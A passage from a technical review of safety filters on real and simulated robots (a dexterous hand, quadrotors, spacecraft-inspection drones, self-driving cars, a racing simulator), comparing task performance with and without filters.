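Computing delays also vary on real machines. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a filter adjusted a human operator's commands to a humanoid robot. The filter's optimisation took about 0.5 milliseconds on average, but the work in one control cycle took up to 36.8 milliseconds instead of the planned 20. A safety margin based on the planned cycle time would have been too small for the slowest cycles.

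### A robot hand with and without a filter

Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of the cost on hardware in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*. They tested a robot hand with 16 joints that had 10 seconds to move an object in its grasp to each of a series of target positions and angles without dropping it. One task policy received the object's position from a motion-capture system, and another used a depth camera on the wrist.

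The filter adds a correction δ to every action. It trained in simulation on top of the finished task policy, and until the hand dropped the object it earned a reward on each step of

1 / (1 + *w*‖δ‖²/16).

The filter therefore receives the most reward for keeping hold of the object with small corrections, and none for reaching targets. A lower *w* lets it make larger corrections. The researchers set *w* to 0.5 for the main trial.

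The trial used four objects and six wrist orientations. Every version of the system had the same 50 targets for each combination of object and orientation. The trial covered 4,800 targets over 13.3 hours. The table uses a tolerance of 2 centimetres or 1 centimetre, each with a corresponding limit on the angle.

| | Motion capture, no filter | Motion capture, filter | Wrist camera, no filter | Wrist camera, filter |
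|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets reached within 2 cm | 95.2% | 91.5% | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Targets reached within 1 cm | 75.6% | 67.2% | 38.3% | 31.8% |
| Drops in 1,200 targets | 16 | 4 | 88 | 46 |
| Targets reached before first drop, out of 50 | 31.8 | 42.9 | 17.8 | 26.0 |

At the looser tolerance, the motion-capture version lost 44 targets to the filter, which prevented 12 drops. That is about 3.7 targets lost per drop prevented, compared with about 1.5 for the camera version. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a drop. In the trial, a drop had little effect because the researchers reset the hand and continued with the next target. If a drop ended the job, the filtered hand would get more done, as the last row shows.

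The rubber duck accounted for 29 of the 44 targets lost with motion capture. It also received the largest corrections, averaging 15.4% of the maximum action, compared with 8.5–9.3% for the other objects.

With the duck, the filter reduced the share of targets reached from 92.1% to 91.3% in simulation and from 97.0% to 87.3% on the real hand. The loss was larger on the real hand partly because the unfiltered hand dropped the duck on only 2.3% of targets, compared with 9.1% in simulation, so the filter could recover fewer targets by preventing drops. But this accounts for at most about a third of the difference between the two losses. The test procedures also differed slightly, and the real test had only six runs per version.

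Other tests with the same hand show performance losses that a success rate can miss. When the hand had to spin a lightbulb while holding it at a target, it reached 84 of 100 targets with the filter and 90 without it. It never dropped the bulb in either condition, but it turned the bulb about 40% less with the filter. In another test, the robot arm swung the hand around while the hand rotated an object. The object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 without it, but in three of the filtered trials the lightbulb stopped rotating.

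The filter did worst on longer tasks that combined hand and arm movements, such as picking up a wineglass or screwing in a lightbulb. The robot completed 18 of 25 attempts without the filter and 12 of 25 with it, even with *w* raised to 1.5 to keep corrections small. Neither the task policy nor the filter had trained on these tasks, and there were too few attempts to measure the difference precisely.

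A filter that changes only the robot's speed may preserve task success better. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes one for policies learned from human demonstrations. The filter slows the robot when a person is near but keeps it on its planned path. In real-world tests, average success was about 80% both with and without the filter, though the success rate doesn't measure any time lost by slowing down.

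### Spacecraft inspection flown by drones

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, used quadrotors to reproduce the movements of a small spacecraft that had to fly around another spacecraft and inspect 99 points on it. A correcting filter enforced rules, including a speed limit of about 0.3 metres per second at the starting distance of just under 50 metres.

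Two of the flights used the same neural controller, which had trained without a filter. With the filter on, the spacecraft no longer inspected every point, but it used 10 metres per second less delta-v, a measure of fuel use. The training reward counts that saving as equal to inspecting ten points, so the filter may have raised return while preventing the spacecraft from finishing its task.

Drones flew both paths, but the researchers calculated the performance loss from the inspected points and fuel use in simulation. The controller and filter received only the simulated spacecraft's state, and the drone followed the path they produced. The researchers describe only one such flight with the filter and one without.

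They repeated both flights using the drone's measured position and speed as the input. One metre of simulated space corresponded to 1.5 centimetres in the laboratory, so every error in measured position became about 65 times larger for the controller. Even without the spacecraft filter, the controller's thrust chattered as it reacted to the noise. The path drifted towards a wall, and the laboratory's own collision filter took over. The result was similar with the spacecraft filter on. These flights show that noise can cause extra takeovers, but they don't isolate how much the spacecraft filter itself reduced performance.

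In a third experiment, a controller deliberately steered towards a collision. The filter held the spacecraft near the 10-metre safety boundary, but with measured positions the spacecraft crossed it. Preventing that would probably require a margin for measurement error.

### A blind spot that makes a quadrotor chatter

Brunke and colleagues trace some chattering to a blind spot in the filter. Suppose a drone's safety margin is

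*h* = 1 − *px*² − *qv*²,

where *x* is its height relative to the middle of the permitted range, *v* is its vertical speed, and *p* and *q* are positive constants. If its acceleration is *u*, the margin changes at the rate

−2*pxv* − 2*qvu*.

When *v* is zero, this rate is zero for any *u*. A drone that is momentarily at rest at the top of its range can therefore accelerate upwards at full power without violating the filter's condition. By the next check it has left the safe set. The filter then pushes it back, and the cycle can repeat.

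The solution is to use two barrier functions with blind spots at different speeds, so that at least one can always restrict the command. In a test on a real quadrotor, the blind spots were at 2.5 metres per second upwards and downwards, well above any vertical speed the combined filter allowed.

Both filters ran 60 times per second with the same task controller, which followed an unsafe path. With one barrier function, the drone oscillated and left the safe set, whereas with two it stayed inside and did not oscillate. This paired comparison included no unfiltered flight and did not measure task performance.

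### When the safety monitor has poorer perception

A safety monitor often uses simpler perception software than the task policy because engineers need to verify it. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured the effect on a self-driving car, but only in simulation. An earlier safety layer detected obstacles with lidar but had no lane information, so it could brake for an obstacle beside the car's lane. The new version gets lane boundaries from the learned driving software. It brakes for obstacles in the car's lane, eases off the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

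The researchers placed an obstacle in a nearby lane and made the driving software fail to detect it. The car completed all ten runs without a safety layer, one of ten with the earlier version of the layer, and seven of ten with the new version. Any full stop ended the run, so the failures include cases where a real car might have driven on.

Completed runs took an average of 10.5 seconds without a safety layer and 15.1 seconds with the new one. In an example run, the unfiltered car went too fast for the safety layer to guarantee that it could stop in time. Some of the extra time is therefore needed to guarantee a stop, and better lane information would not eliminate that part. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unfiltered car crashed every time, while both safety layers always stopped it.

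Using learned lane detection also adds a risk. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if only obstacle detection fails, but not if lane detection fails too. Suppose both have failed, each fault has a 50% chance of causing an accident if nothing blocks it, and the lane fault has a 50% chance of disabling the safety layer. The probability of an accident is then 50% with the earlier safety layer, 62.5% with the new one and 75% with none.

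In a second simulator, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle to the route planner, which could then plan a way around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. All these tests assumed stationary obstacles and working sensors, so they don't show how sensor noise would affect the result.

### Guessing what an off-road driver wants

Janwani, Daş and colleagues (*A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2023) tested a correcting filter on a tracked off-road robot that a person drove by remote control around a traffic cone. They gave the filter three backups. One drives forwards while turning away from the cone, another drives directly away from it without turning, and the third reverses while turning to face it. Each backup allows the driver different routes.

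A neural network uses about 0.75 seconds of the robot's movement and the driver's commands to choose the backup controller that best fits what the driver seems to want. It learned from examples in which drivers had marked their preferred backup, and it reached 97% accuracy. At about 20 choices per second, it could still be wrong every couple of seconds if its errors were independent. A wrong choice may obstruct the driver but should not endanger the robot, because the filter changes backups only when the new one would also be safe.

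Janwani and colleagues report that some of the single backups prevented the driver from reaching the goal, while the switching system never did. They don't give the number of runs, task times or intervention rates, so their result demonstrates the problem but doesn't measure its size. In 12 real attempts in the humanoid switching trial, the filter changed the operator's commands on 8.45% of eligible cycles in one arrangement and 26.78% in another, but we can't tell from these figures whether the changes slowed the work.

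### Gradual corrections for racing drivers

The largest study with people, *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025), compared two filters in a racing simulator. Both used the same learned estimate of safety, *V*, which is the predicted smallest distance between the car and the track edge or another car if the car drives as safely as possible from now on. *Q* is the same prediction for a particular action in the current state.

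The first, called last-resort, is a switching filter that takes over when *V* reaches zero. The second, called human-centred, is a correcting filter whose action must satisfy

*Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ γ*V*(*x*).

With γ set to 0.7, the predicted margin can shrink by at most 30% per step. As with other control barrier functions, corrections therefore start before the margin runs out. The driver still has a lot of freedom, because at 30 steps per second the margin can shrink by 97% in a third of a second. The filter searches for an action among mixtures of the driver's command and the fallback's. With both filters, on-screen arrows showed the driver each correction.

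The 83 participants used a real steering wheel and pedals, but the car and track were simulated and the seat did not move. Most had ordinary driving experience and little or no racing experience. Each drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in an assigned group and five more minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the human-centred filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had no filter. No participant knew which group they were in.

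The human-centred filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, during 30.3% of driving time compared with 19.7%, but changed the commands less, by 0.184 on average compared with 0.305. Comparing only how often they intervened would therefore have made the less intrusive filter look worse. The averages appear to include the time when the filters were inactive. If so, the average change while a filter was active was about 0.61 for the human-centred filter and 1.55 for the last-resort one.

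Drivers with the human-centred filter had almost no accidents, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. The difference in accidents between the human-centred and last-resort filters was not statistically significant. Drivers with the human-centred filter felt more in control and found the driving smoother than those with the last-resort filter, but did not differ significantly from unassisted drivers on either measure. They were also more satisfied than both other groups.

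The study found no significant difference in lap times. The group with the human-centred filter was the only one to average under three minutes in the middle session. After an accident, the car had to restart from a standstill, so preventing accidents shortened lap times. A filter could therefore slow a driver's accident-free laps without raising the average. Skilled racers, who have fewer accidents to prevent, might lose more time than these participants did.

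When the filters were switched off for the last session, both assisted groups became slower, while the unassisted group kept improving. The assisted drivers may have come to rely on the filters, much as some learned policies do, but the differences were not significant.

Chuang and colleagues tested the same two types of filter on their simulated hand with the rubber duck. The last-resort filter reached 79.3% of targets and dropped the duck on 8.2% of them. The human-centred type, which corrects gradually, again did better, reaching 82.0% with drops on 4.8% at one setting. Their own filter outperformed both, reaching 91.3% with drops on 4.5%.

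### Costs measured only in simulation

The robot hand trial shows that a filter can reduce success and precision on real hardware. Recovery RL's trial on a surgical robot and the Crazyflie flights by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared ways of training. None of these hardware trials separately measures the losses caused by a backup that ignores the task, an overly small safe set and unnecessary takeovers. The evidence on each cause still comes from simulation.

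Chuang and colleagues also measured how the hand's performance changes with caution only in simulation, where they tried five values of *w* from 0 to 2 for each object. For the knife, lightbulb and wineglass, the filter prevented many drops with little loss of success, while the duck lost the most success as safety increased. The main hardware trial used only one of those settings, so nobody knows whether the real hand's performance would change in the same way.
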